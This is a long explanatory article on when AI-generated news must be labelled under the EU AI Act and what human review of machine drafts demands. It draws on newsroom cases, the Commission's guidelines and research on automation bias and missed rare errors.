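A formal check therefore fails even if a senior editor does it. A checklist also fails if somebody confirms that the draft has a headline, a byline and two named sources but nobody has looked at what the sources said. Because automated review is excluded, it is also not enough for an editor to approve whatever a second AI system has passed.

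Under the guidelines, any substantive AI intervention after the review voids the exception. Suppose an editor approves a report on a flood at ten, and at noon an AI system rewrites two paragraphs using new casualty figures from a feed. The outlet must then label the new version or have somebody review it. An automatic correction of a misspelt word would probably not count as substantive. Letting a search-optimisation tool rewrite a headline after approval is riskier, because a few new words can present an allegation as fact.

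Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it. The outlet should publish the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or function somewhere easy to find, such as its legal notice. Readers can then find out whom to complain to, but the outlet need not reveal who reviewed the story.

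The table below gives every example in this part of the guidelines and shows which ones were already in the Commission's May draft.

| Text | Who examined it | Label needed? | In the May draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article that AI altered | The editor-in-chief exercised editorial control | No | Yes |
| AI summary of a newspaper article | The editor-in-chief exercised editorial control | No | No |
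| Academic blog that AI altered | Colleagues carried out an internal peer review | No | Yes |
| AI-generated public safety warning | A public official approved it | No | Yes |
| AI-generated sustainability report of a listed company | Professionals such as compliance staff | No | No |
| AI-supported translation of a human-written article | Somebody reviewed the translation | No | No |
| Website of AI-generated articles on EU policy | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
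| AI-generated articles that a second AI system edited | A human editor checked the grammar | Yes | Yes |
| Self-published AI-generated book on climate change | Nobody competent | Yes | No |

The Commission's examples, though numerous, give limited guidance on what counts as substantive review. In most of those that need no label, the Commission simply assumes that a proper review has taken place. The safety warning is the least informative example, because it mentions only that a public official "approved" the warning, which would also be true of a cursory approval. The examples that do need a label are clear cases, since nobody examined the substance at all. No example covers an editor who reads a draft with some care but checks none of it.

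### What changed between May and July

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, put out for consultation on 8 May, already required a deliberate examination of the substance and ruled out spell-checks, bare policies and cursory approval. But they mentioned fact-checking only as one possible ground for an editorial entity's decision, not as a minimum for human review. The exclusion of automated review and the rule about AI changes after sign-off were also new in the July text. The reviewer's "relevant competence" was changed to "relevant knowledge", which may be slightly easier to show.

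Other changes helped established media. In July the Commission added that its definitions do not affect the review procedures and professional standards that already apply to media service providers, broadly the outlets and broadcasters with editorial responsibility for what they offer the public. It also said these companies may rely on their existing editorial processes to benefit from the exception. The draft had said only that organisations might also rely on relevant professional standards.

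The better reading of these additions is that a newspaper may use its existing processes to meet the two conditions, but has to change them if they fall short. If existing processes were enough in themselves, a newspaper whose night editor glances at AI summaries and releases them could leave out the label, and the other requirements could have little effect. The Commission describes professional standards as a way to demonstrate compliance with the requirements, and it does not exempt media companies from the list of checks that do not qualify. The Act also contains no general exception for the press.

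An editor who relies on the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, could miss the stricter rules in the July text. The page's definition of human review leaves out the fact-checking minimum, and its list of inadequate checks does not mention automated review. On these points, the page is a fair summary of the May draft but is missing what the July text added.

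### Whether supervision without reading is enough

An editor-in-chief might approve the prompts, hire the staff and meet the engineers every Monday, while the system publishes its drafts without anybody opening them. Her employer could argue that she has editorial control, because lawmakers wrote "human review *or* editorial control", and the second term would add nothing if control required review. The employer could also point out that editors-in-chief of large newspapers don't read every item, and that in audiovisual law a company can have effective control through its general policies.

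This argument would have some force under the Act alone, but even there the exception depends on what the text itself has undergone, and Thursday's story did not go through Monday's meeting. The European Commission's guidelines weaken the argument further. They require control over the content in practice, which the mere existence of a policy does not satisfy. They also reject cursory approval, whether by "the human reviewer or the editorial entity", and the editor-in-chief in this example has not given even that.

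The "or" can still distinguish human review from editorial control. A toxicologist who checks a newspaper's draft on pesticides carries out human review, even if she cannot stop the story. A news editor who is not an expert on pesticides still exercises editorial control when she questions the sources, corrects a figure and decides to publish. On this reading either person is enough, and both have engaged with the text. An editor-in-chief can also delegate to desk editors who open the drafts, because the Commission refers to an editorial entity and does not require its most senior member to act. Reviewing only a sample would not cover the drafts that nobody opened.

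The definition of human review includes a minimum of fact-checking, but for editorial control, fact-checking is only an example of the grounds for a decision. The Commission's wording therefore leaves room for an outlet to argue that an experienced editor exercised editorial control if she read the draft and judged its sources reliable, even though she verified nothing. The Commission probably did not intend editorial control to be so much easier to meet than human review.

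### Four drafts on an editor's desk

If an editor has only spell-checked a machine draft about hospital waiting times, the outlet has to label the story. Hospital waiting times are a matter of public interest, and the Commission gives correcting spelling as an example of an inadequate check. The outlet has to label the story even if the editor had the authority to reject it and is named in the legal notice.

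The next draft resembles Hoodline's story about the New York bill. Suppose an editor reads every sentence, cuts a repetition, decides that the sponsors' press release is a credible source and approves the draft without opening the bill. This is not human review under the guidelines, because she did not check the facts. The outlet could use the gap in the definition to claim editorial control, but a regulator could answer that she had no substantive ground for trusting a February press release about a text that the legislature passed in June. A cautious outlet would add the label or check the draft against the bill.

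The Commission lists a reviewed translation among its examples, so it evidently thinks that an unreviewed one would need a label. It does not say whether a Danish newspaper that uses AI to translate an English news agency's report must check the agency's facts again. Newspapers seldom do that when a human translates agency copy, and the clause about existing procedures supports the same practice here. It would make sense for the reviewer to concentrate on what the machine could have changed, such as names, numbers, quotations and negatives. If "charged" has become "convicted", the Danish text may still read well, and an editor who knows no English or never opens the original has no way to notice the change.

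The last case is an automated page of election results. If ordinary software places official figures in a fixed template, the rule probably does not apply, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A generative system might instead write a paragraph for each of 400 constituencies and publish it as soon as the count arrives. Election results are a matter of public interest, and nobody would have examined the paragraphs.

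The outlet may have tested the system carefully on the previous election, and a program may compare every figure with the official count. Both precautions are sensible, but neither is human review of these paragraphs, because the test took place before they were written and the comparison is automated. The outlet therefore has to label the page or delay each paragraph until a person has checked it. With a clear label, it can lawfully publish at once. A page of amateur football scores would probably need no label, because few people would call the scores a matter of public debate.

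### The records in the Code of Practice

An outlet that leaves out the label may have to show that it was entitled to. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published on 10 June 2026, offers one way to do this. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. Commitment 4 of its section for deployers covers human review.

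Media service providers that already follow editorial standards under media law or self-regulation may apply their existing procedures. Every other signatory, such as a company with a news blog, must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. It must also describe the organisational measures and staff that the signatory devotes to adequate review.

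Bontcheva and colleagues add that signatories do not have to document the review of individual texts, though they may choose to record further information about a review or about the AI system's part in a text. A signatory could have a sound policy that names two reviewers but no record of whether either of them opened yesterday's story. A regulator with doubts about that story would need other evidence that it was reviewed.

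In a separate commitment on internal processes, signatories agree to document how they carry out their disclosure duties. The documentation may consist of a general description and some real examples, and media companies can again use their existing procedures if those are adequate. Signatories also promise to look into substantiated reports of wrong or missing labels and to correct breaches without undue delay. An outside fact-checker who shows that an AI system produced an unlabelled article without any review can therefore expect the signatory to act, but not to disclose who approved the article.

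Of these texts, only the Act binds publishers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The guidelines may still matter a good deal in practice, since they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out.

Even their status as guidelines has been slightly uncertain. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved only the content on 20 July and said that the guidelines would apply after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, says that the Commission has adopted them but gives no separate date for formal adoption. It offers them in every official EU language except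 Romanian.

The Code binds only those who sign it. Regulators will focus on whether signatories keep its commitments, and may treat compliance as a reason to reduce a fine. An outlet that has not signed should expect more questions and be ready to explain its own measures, for example by comparing them with the Code. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. A newspaper that signs and has recognised editorial standards takes on few new duties under Commitment 4, so readers can infer little from its signature alone about how closely it reviews machine drafts.

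### The declaration to large platforms

Article 18(1) of the European Media Freedom Act, in force since August 2025, uses the same words for another purpose. It requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to let media outlets formally declare, among other things, that they subject any AI-generated content they provide to human review or editorial control.

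Outlets have a reason to make the declaration, because a platform that accepts it must normally explain its decision and allow 24 hours for a reply before suspending the outlet or restricting its content for breaking the platform's terms. That warning could be valuable during an election to a newspaper that gets much of its audience from social media.

The declaration is broader than Article 50(4) because it covers AI-generated content of every kind, including pictures and sports reports. The outlet with 400 unread constituency paragraphs can comply fully with the AI Act by labelling them, but it still could not truthfully make this declaration. The Media Freedom Act comes closer than the AI Act to a general promise of review, but only for outlets that choose to seek its protection.

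The Media Freedom Act does not define human review or editorial control. The Commission wrote its July definitions for the AI Act, but the EU adopted both laws in 2024 with nearly identical wording on these points, and it would be odd if a glance at the headline were enough for one and not for the other. Under the Media Freedom Act, a platform with reasonable doubts about whether an outlet is subject to editorial regulation must ask the relevant regulator or self-regulatory body. The Act requires no similar check when a platform doubts the outlet's statement on AI, so a false statement could stand for a long time.

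### Objections and enforcement

Publishers have grounds to complain that the AI Act treats similar texts unequally. If a reporter writes a 90-word summary of a colleague's article, no EU law requires anyone to fact-check it. If an AI system writes an equally accurate summary, the newspaper has to check it or label it. The complaint is weaker because the Commission lets newspapers use their existing editorial processes, and because they can always choose the label. But a label may make readers distrust a correct story, and a small newsroom may not have anyone free to do the checking. Google, which has signed the Code, told Hamit's readers that overlapping labels and legal notices could also confuse people.

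Press freedom raises a harder problem, because a state authority that asks a newspaper how it reviewed a political story comes close to supervising the newsroom. Bontcheva and colleagues write that Commitment 4 must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources. That condition protects a newspaper from having to reveal a confidential informant to prove that it checked a claim. It also makes it harder to expose a newspaper that falsely says it reviewed a story, because the best evidence of a real check may be notes that the newspaper is entitled to keep secret.

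National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers are available. An insider's report could matter a great deal, since an unlabelled machine draft that no one has read may look exactly like a reviewed one.

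The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a local news company with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000. Publishers had no extra time to adapt, and a text that AI generated in July still needed a label or a review if it ran in August. News coverage since August seems to contain no case against a publisher, although a regulator may open an inquiry without announcing it.

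## What a reviewer must know to catch an error

What a reviewer has to know depends on the kind of fault in the draft. A pensions specialist has the subject knowledge that the European Commission asks for, but she also needs a minister's speech to check whether the minister really said the words quoted in the draft.

A *visible fault* is one the reviewer can find by reading the draft alone, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, a name with two spellings, or a clumsy sentence. A *source fault* is a mismatch between the draft and its source material, such as a wrong figure or an invented quotation, and the reviewer can find it only by opening that material. Finding a *context fault* requires knowledge that is in neither the draft nor the source material. For example, the draft may leave out something important, report old news as new, or repeat another outlet's work without credit.

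### How the faults look in print

Generative systems leave some visible faults that human writers almost never do. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. In May 2026 *The Telegraph* ran an article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping with a paragraph offering two additional subheadings. In July *Marie Claire Australia* published a paragraph explaining why one phrase about a film character sounded more natural than another. Anyone who read either paragraph would have noticed the problem, so leftovers like these are good evidence that nobody read the final version closely, although somebody may have pasted them in after an earlier version had passed review.

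Source faults can look normal. In April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign. He had not used the word. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the paper took more than two weeks to correct it. The remark was plausible for an opposition leader, so an editor who knew Canadian politics well might have been less suspicious than one who knew nothing about it. The only reliable check was to look up the speech.

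Sometimes AI-generated text has no source. In May 2026, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs from an article after a reporter used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from one of the paper's earlier stories. The reporter had never given the tool that story, but the tool produced experts and quotations anyway. A reviewer who compared the summary with the earlier story would have discovered the problem.

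A book review in *The New York Times* had a context fault. The freelance reviewer's AI tool had added language from a *Guardian* review of the same novel, which he didn't notice but a reader eventually did. His editor could have compared the text with the novel and found nothing wrong. To catch the copying, she would have had to know the *Guardian* review or run a program that searches for matching text.

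### When the reviewer did the reporting

Norwegian newspapers began publishing AI-written summaries of their articles in 2023. That September, VG, the country's largest newspaper, ran a summary saying that somebody had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. He had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the language model had misread a word, according to *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. VG's sports editor apologised. At the newspapers that work with Christoph Trattner, a professor of information science at the University of Bergen, an editor now reads every summary before it runs.

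Whoever wrote the Haaland article would have spotted the mistake at once. Another editor would have had good reason to doubt that a famous footballer had been shot, since that would have been the day's main news, but would have had to open the article to find out what had happened.

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much work this kind of checking takes. None of them had measured it. Jan Stian Vold, development editor at the regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, gave the most detailed answer. His reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own each day. The newspaper does not currently let AI write those stories, but AI does write a short version of each finished one, which the reporter and then an editor check.

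Vold estimates that reporters can check the short version of their own story in a few seconds to about two minutes, and that the editor then spends another minute or two on it. A reporter takes three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. About one AI version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or because it misses what the reporter considers the main point. Vold says that hallucinations (invented content) almost never occur, and that as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

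Trattner says that these are one editor's estimates. He also discloses that *Bergens Tidende* and its owner, Schibsted Media, help to fund the research centre he directs, and that he is preparing a grant application with the third organisation, the local paper Fjell-Ljom. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but a newspaper would like its checks to be quick and effective, and nobody outside it timed them. Vold can count only the faults that somebody noticed, so more than one in ten summaries may be faulty.

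The saving is modest even if the estimates are right. The two checks together take about one to four minutes, compared with three to five minutes for writing the summary. The reporter usually saves time. Whether the newspaper does depends partly on whether an editor would also have read a summary written by the reporter.

VG, which Schibsted also owns, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model proposes a headline, search terms and similar details, and a second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

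The second model may reject good suggestions and let bad ones through, and the one-in-six figure doesn't show how often it does either, so the figure shouldn't be read as an error rate. It also isn't comparable with the one in ten at *Bergens Tidende*, where people judge summaries of whole stories.

Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's AI unit, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She meant AI-generated content in general, while Vold's seemingly contradictory view was about the summary of a text that a reporter has just finished. Trattner suggests two reasons for the difference but admits that he cannot separate them. A narrow task may produce fewer errors, and a person who knows the material may spot the remaining ones faster (though people who know a story well can also overlook mistakes in it).

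Trattner compares the newsroom with ordinary offices. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American employees, who reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Trattner attributes this to office workers often checking documents they had no part in making, so that they must first find out what a correct version would contain. That is plausible, but the surveys cannot confirm it, because they rely on employees' own reports about documents much longer than a news summary.

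Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's *Plain Dealer*, has AI write whole articles but tries to keep the reporter's knowledge in the process. A reporter gathers the facts and sends notes and quotations to Joshua Newman, whom the newsroom hired in January 2026 as its "AI rewrite specialist". Newman has the system write the article and reviews it. He then returns it to the reporter for a final check, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. Both Newman and the reporter verify the quotations, because the newsroom has found that the system is most likely to make mistakes there, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

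The last step is valuable because the reporter heard the speaker, while Newman can only compare the quotation with the notes. It is less valuable when a story just rewrites a press release, because a reporter who has only forwarded the release knows little more about it than Newman does. Some stories are of this kind, as Chris Quinn, the editor, expects reporters in three suburban counties to file four stories a day with the help of AI.

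Leila Atassi, the editor in charge of the desk, told CJR in February that errors come up but that none had reached publication. The desk was only weeks old, and she could know only about errors that somebody had found. One current or former journalist at the paper told The Spokesman-Review anonymously that AI-generated stories run with minimal guardrails, despite claims that editors check them thoroughly. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story, and an outsider can't tell from these statements who is right.

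In September 2026 Cleveland.com put the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, on a story that came out while she was on her honeymoon. Tobitt reports that Durbin said she had neither written nor reviewed a word of it. The site removed her name, called the byline an error and credited its Express Desk, which uses AI tools. The story may well have been accurate, and somebody else may have checked it, but a reader who saw Durbin's name would have assumed that a reporter who knew the subject had vouched for it.

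Even a reporter who did the work herself can be misled by her own notes. Ars Technica, a technology site, fired its reporter Benj Edwards in March 2026 for publishing invented quotations. Edwards says he pasted an engineer's blog post into ChatGPT and unknowingly ended up with a paraphrase of the engineer's words in his outline, which he then used as a direct quotation. He needed to check the finished story against the blog post, because it would have matched his outline.

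### When the reviewer has only the draft

Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher with around 25 titles, is testing a process in which no journalist knows the story before the final check. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* describes a chain of AI agents, programs that each do part of the work. The agents use a database of news agencies, parliaments and companies to choose a topic, then write the story, find pictures, and run legal and factual checks. A person reviews the result and publishes it.

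That reviewer has not made any calls or attended any meetings. She can still review the article well if she has time to open and read the sources, and the fact-checking agent may point her to doubtful passages. But she starts in the same position as the office workers in Trattner's comparison. If she reads just the finished article, she can find only the visible faults and the claims she already knows are wrong.

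Nota, an American company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, launched 11 local news sites in September 2025. Their stories were meant to draw on public material such as press releases and videos of council meetings. Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, said every story was "fact-checked and written by our editorial staff", according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). Poynter (2026), a journalism nonprofit, then found more than 70 stories containing uncredited text, reporting or photographs from at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets. Nota took down all 11 sites by the end of March 2026.

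By then the editorial staff was two part-time editors. One of them, Jorge Rodriguez, is a science and environment specialist who lives in Guatemala and says he would not normally accept a job covering an American county. He told Poynter that the goal was 10 to 15 stories a day. He would find a source, often a local outlet's article, put it through Nota's tools, look over the result and publish it. In *Jorge Rodriguez public statement* (2026), he accepts responsibility but says that Nota had no clear guidelines and no editors overseeing the work. Brandau blames contractors for failing to follow the company's standards.

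Each man has a reason to blame the other, so the stories themselves are better evidence. One shortened the artist Georgia O'Keeffe's name to "Ga. O'Keeffe", which any attentive reader could have caught. Others had errors that an editor could have found by checking the original article. Nota's sites put quotation marks around paraphrases, and around sentences that were not quotations in the original.

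One visible fault in a Nota story about a high school fight was also a clue to the copying. The story said that "The Star" was not naming the students, but it mentioned no such newspaper anywhere else. The sentence came from *The Kansas City Star*, which had published the original story the same day. A reviewer who wondered what "The Star" was could have searched for the name and found the original.

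Nota reported on 3 March 2026 that the Utah legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. The Salt Lake City station KSL had reported the same thing on 29 February 2024, and the bill had since become law. A reviewer who compared Nota's draft with the text of KSL's story would have found that they agreed. To catch the error, she would have had to notice the date on KSL's story or know that the bill was already law.

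Rodriguez knowingly chose other people's articles as his source, so knowing more about the source would not have prevented the copying. The reporter's check at *Bergens Tidende* has the same limit, because a reporter who misunderstood an interview will approve a summary that repeats the misunderstanding. A second reviewer helps here only if she asks where the material came from.

Dulce Ramos worked on the Nota sites until December with the same tools. She says she used only official websites and public images, and listened to board meetings to understand the discussion. She produced 10 to 15 stories a week, about as many as Rodriguez's goal for a day. Tom Lappas publishes the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia, one of the outlets that Nota copied. He doubts that anyone could work as Ramos did on Nota's budget. Brandau had put the cost of a story at less than $10, and Lappas told Poynter that this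 leaves no time to watch a three-hour recording of a meeting.

### Ten claims in a council story

Suppose an AI system drafts a 400-word story about a council's decision to close the swimming pool in Norwick, an invented town. It worked from the meeting agenda, which includes a report by council staff, and a resident's social media post about the meeting. The draft contains ten checkable claims.

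| Claim in the draft | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The council voted 6–3 to close the pool for repairs | A call to the council clerk |
| The repairs will cost $1.2 million | The agenda |
| A state grant will pay $400,000 of this | The agenda |
| The grant covers a third of the cost | The draft alone |
| Staff recommended starting work on 1 March | The agenda |
| Harlow Builders made the lowest of three bids | The agenda |
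| The pool opened in 1974 | The agenda |
| Councillor Ruth Amey said that "children will pay for this" | A call to Amey |
| The swimming club will move its 140 children to another town's pool | A call to the club |
| The pool has never closed for so long before | A call to the parks department |

The reviewer can check only one of the ten claims from the draft alone, and that check confirms that $400,000 is a third of $1.2 million, not that either figure is right. Five claims need the agenda, and four need a phone call. A recording of the meeting could replace the calls to the clerk and to Amey if the reviewer is willing to search it for the right few minutes.

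Suppose the staff report says that Norwick has only applied for the grant. A reviewer who reads only the draft sees a correct sum and approves it. If she also has the agenda open, she can see that "will pay" is wrong, or at least premature. But the council published the agenda before the meeting, and the state may have approved the grant since, so she has to make a fifth call to find out whether it has.

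A reporter who attended the meeting and had already spoken to the club and the parks department could settle most of this from her notes. The reporters at *Bergens Tidende* can check a summary in seconds because they made their calls before the AI wrote anything. Those checking times do not apply to an editor who did not report the Norwick story and may have to wait until the next day for Amey to call back.

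The article may also leave out something important, even if all ten claims are correct. Suppose that Harlow Builders finished the town's library eight months late last year. Readers would want to know that, but a reviewer could verify every line of the table without learning it. She would have to remember the library or search the archive. *The Independent* has built an AI tool that searches 40 years of its articles and shows a journalist what the paper has already written on a topic, as its chief executive, Christian Broughton, explained at an event that Press Gazette covered. Such a tool can reduce omissions if the paper covered the earlier story.

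At the same event, David Higgerson of Reach, a large British newspaper publisher, described a real case similar to the Norwick story. Reach's drafting tool turned a 35-page planning document about the demolition of a mill into a ten-paragraph story. It put a line from page 33 at the top, which said that the café at the entrance would go too. Reach published the story on Facebook, and the woman who runs the café learned from the post that she would lose it.

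Higgerson told the story as a success, and the tool did find something that a hurried reporter could easily have missed. The document was enough to verify the plan, but it didn't show whether the café's owner knew about it or how she would respond. A reporter who rang her before publication could have included both.

### Links to the source

Some of these checks would be faster if every claim in a machine draft linked to the passage that supports it. In the Norwick draft, the link for the grant would open the staff report at the right page, and the reviewer would see "applied" in the report and "will pay" in the draft. Sentences without a link would also stand out. Links might have exposed the copying at Nota, because a second editor who followed them would have found local newspapers and television stations instead of council documents.

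The system may generate the link as well as the claim, so the reviewer has to verify both. Tobitt gives an example from the website Space Daily. The first sentence of an April 2026 article was a leftover AI response stating that the article would now have exactly four or five links to real, verified addresses. The number of links was apparently decided before the article was written. Nobody had deleted the sentence, so probably nobody had opened the links either.

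The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses AI to repackage its articles for different audiences under its reporters' names, according to Straight Arrow's *Newspaper chain's executives tell journalists to accept AI or face ruin*. McClatchy's *AI Tool Responsibility* appears to be the company's internal rules for the tool, but it was found on an unofficial website and still has a gap to fill in, so it may not be final. It tells staff to verify that a cited source exists and "actually supports what the draft implies". "Implies" is a good word here because every sentence in a draft can match its source while the whole gives a false impression.

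The same rules separate the check for copied wording from fact-checking, citing the Nota case as the reason. A paragraph copied from another newspaper may be accurate, so a reviewer who follows its link and finds that the facts match could approve it.

Links are most useful for catching source faults, such as a wrong figure or an altered quotation. A reviewer who opens the links and reads a little before and after each linked passage can catch these faults much faster than if she had to find the source herself. If she only notices that the links are there, she is trusting the system's choice of sources, which is no safer than trusting its sentences.

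Source links are much less useful when the source is itself wrong or out of date. Hoodline's false claim that New York's bill required human review could have carried a working link to the sponsors' February press release, which did describe such a requirement. The Utah story could have linked to KSL. A system may also link to the sentence that supports a claim and ignore a qualification two pages later, and omitted information has no link. In the Norwick draft, the link beside Amey's words would lead to the resident's post, so the reviewer would still have to ring Amey.

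## Why careful reviewers still miss errors

Suppose the editor of the Norwick story clicks the link beside the claim that a state grant "will pay" $400,000 towards the repairs. The staff report opens at the right page. She sees that the word "grant" and the figure $400,000 match the draft, but misses the word "applied" in the report, which means the grant has been requested, not promised. She moves on to the next claim without correcting the sentence, even though she had the authority to change it and the right document open.

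Psychologists have studied mistakes like this for decades, mostly among pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners. Their work suggests that the editor may have trusted the draft too readily, lost concentration during a long shift, or stopped looking too soon because she seldom finds anything wrong.

### Trusting the draft

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have prompted doubt. It leads to two kinds of mistake, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as the Norwick editor did, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, if a checking program marks two doubtful sentences in a draft, an editor may examine those two and skip a false one that the program left unmarked.

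The editor may have missed the Norwick mistake because she read the draft before the staff report. She already believed that the grant was certain, so she looked in the report for confirmation and accepted a partial match. If she had read the report first, she would probably have noticed that the council was still waiting for an answer.

The clearest figures on automation bias come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

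The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops somewhat overstate the harm, because the higher figures include cases in which a correct suggestion helped. Still, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although reading mammograms is part of their job.

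Other medical research points to a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, covering tasks such as reading heart traces and prescribing drugs, which found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

Editors are trained to doubt what they read, and their experience probably protects them from automation bias to some extent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that fitted their normal work. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The studies that found bias among experts doing realistic work mostly found a weaker effect. But Dratsch's radiologists show that experience can leave much of the bias in place.

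A warning in the staff handbook is unlikely to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments then available and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also found it in teams as well as in individuals, so adding a second editor may not prevent it.

### Losing concentration

People who watch for occasional events get worse at it over time. In a classic experiment in the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals on their screens. He asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer made a double jump, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after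 that. The double jumps were easy to see, so the decline wasn't due to a lack of skill.

Reviewing machine drafts is less monotonous than watching a clock, because an editor sets her own pace, reads about different subjects, and can take breaks. Mackworth's result applies best to an editor who spends a night approving short, similar items from an automated feed, such as company results or weather reports.

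There is little evidence on how many AI-written news items a person can judge before tiring. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge whether news texts were written by a person or a language model, and whether they were genuine or fake. Participants could not reliably tell the machine's texts from human ones. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, which they attribute to fatigue. An outlet should not turn that number into a quota. Participants made 2,318 judgements in total, about two each, so at most 43 people can have reached 30. They also had no sources to check, and a reviewer who opens documents and makes phone calls may tire after fewer texts, or more.

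Competing work may matter more than the length of the shift. Parasuraman and Manzey use the term *complacency* for poor monitoring of an automated system, and they found that it occurs when people are also doing other tasks. Editors on many news desks work under these conditions. An editor who reviews machine drafts while answering reporters and watching a press conference has good reason to focus on the reporters, since the drafts usually look fine.

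*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes it as well established that monitoring declines when a machine takes over a task, and that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent the decline. A newsroom could try this by having its reviewers write every fifth or tenth story themselves from the source material. This would also maintain their knowledge of where errors come from, but the outlet would lose some of the time it hoped to save.

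### Missing what is rare

Even a rested and sceptical editor is more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool, such as a hammer, in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

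The usual explanation is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Somebody who finds a tool in every second picture learns to keep looking, but after fifty empty pictures, the same person has learned to answer "nothing there" quickly, after looking at less of each picture. Researchers call this a low quitting threshold. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that many misses occur because the observer never looked directly at the target.

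The effect is larger for extremely rare things. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item to find, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* suggests that an editor who finds plenty of small faults may still miss the rarer, serious ones. In one of its experiments, people looked for two kinds of target, and the researchers made one kind rarer without changing the total number. People missed more of the rarer kind. A general loss of vigilance can't explain this, because they were finding targets as often as before.

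This result could matter at a newspaper such as *Bergens Tidende*, which estimates that clumsy grammar is far more common in AI summaries than invented content. An editor there gets regular practice at finding clumsy sentences but almost none at finding invented facts.

Readers can be better off when AI systems improve, despite the low-prevalence effect. The *fault rate* is the share of machine drafts with at least one fault that needs correcting, and the *detection rate* is the share of those faulty drafts that the reviewer catches. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 16% of the tools when a tenth of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If editors missed faulty drafts at the same rates, 1,000 drafts would leave 16 faulty stories in print at a fault rate of 10%, and three at a fault rate of 1%. Readers would see fewer errors even though the detection rate had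 fallen from 84% to 70%. But the editor would have to read 1,000 drafts to catch seven faulty ones, and a manager might reasonably ask whether that was a good use of the editor's time.

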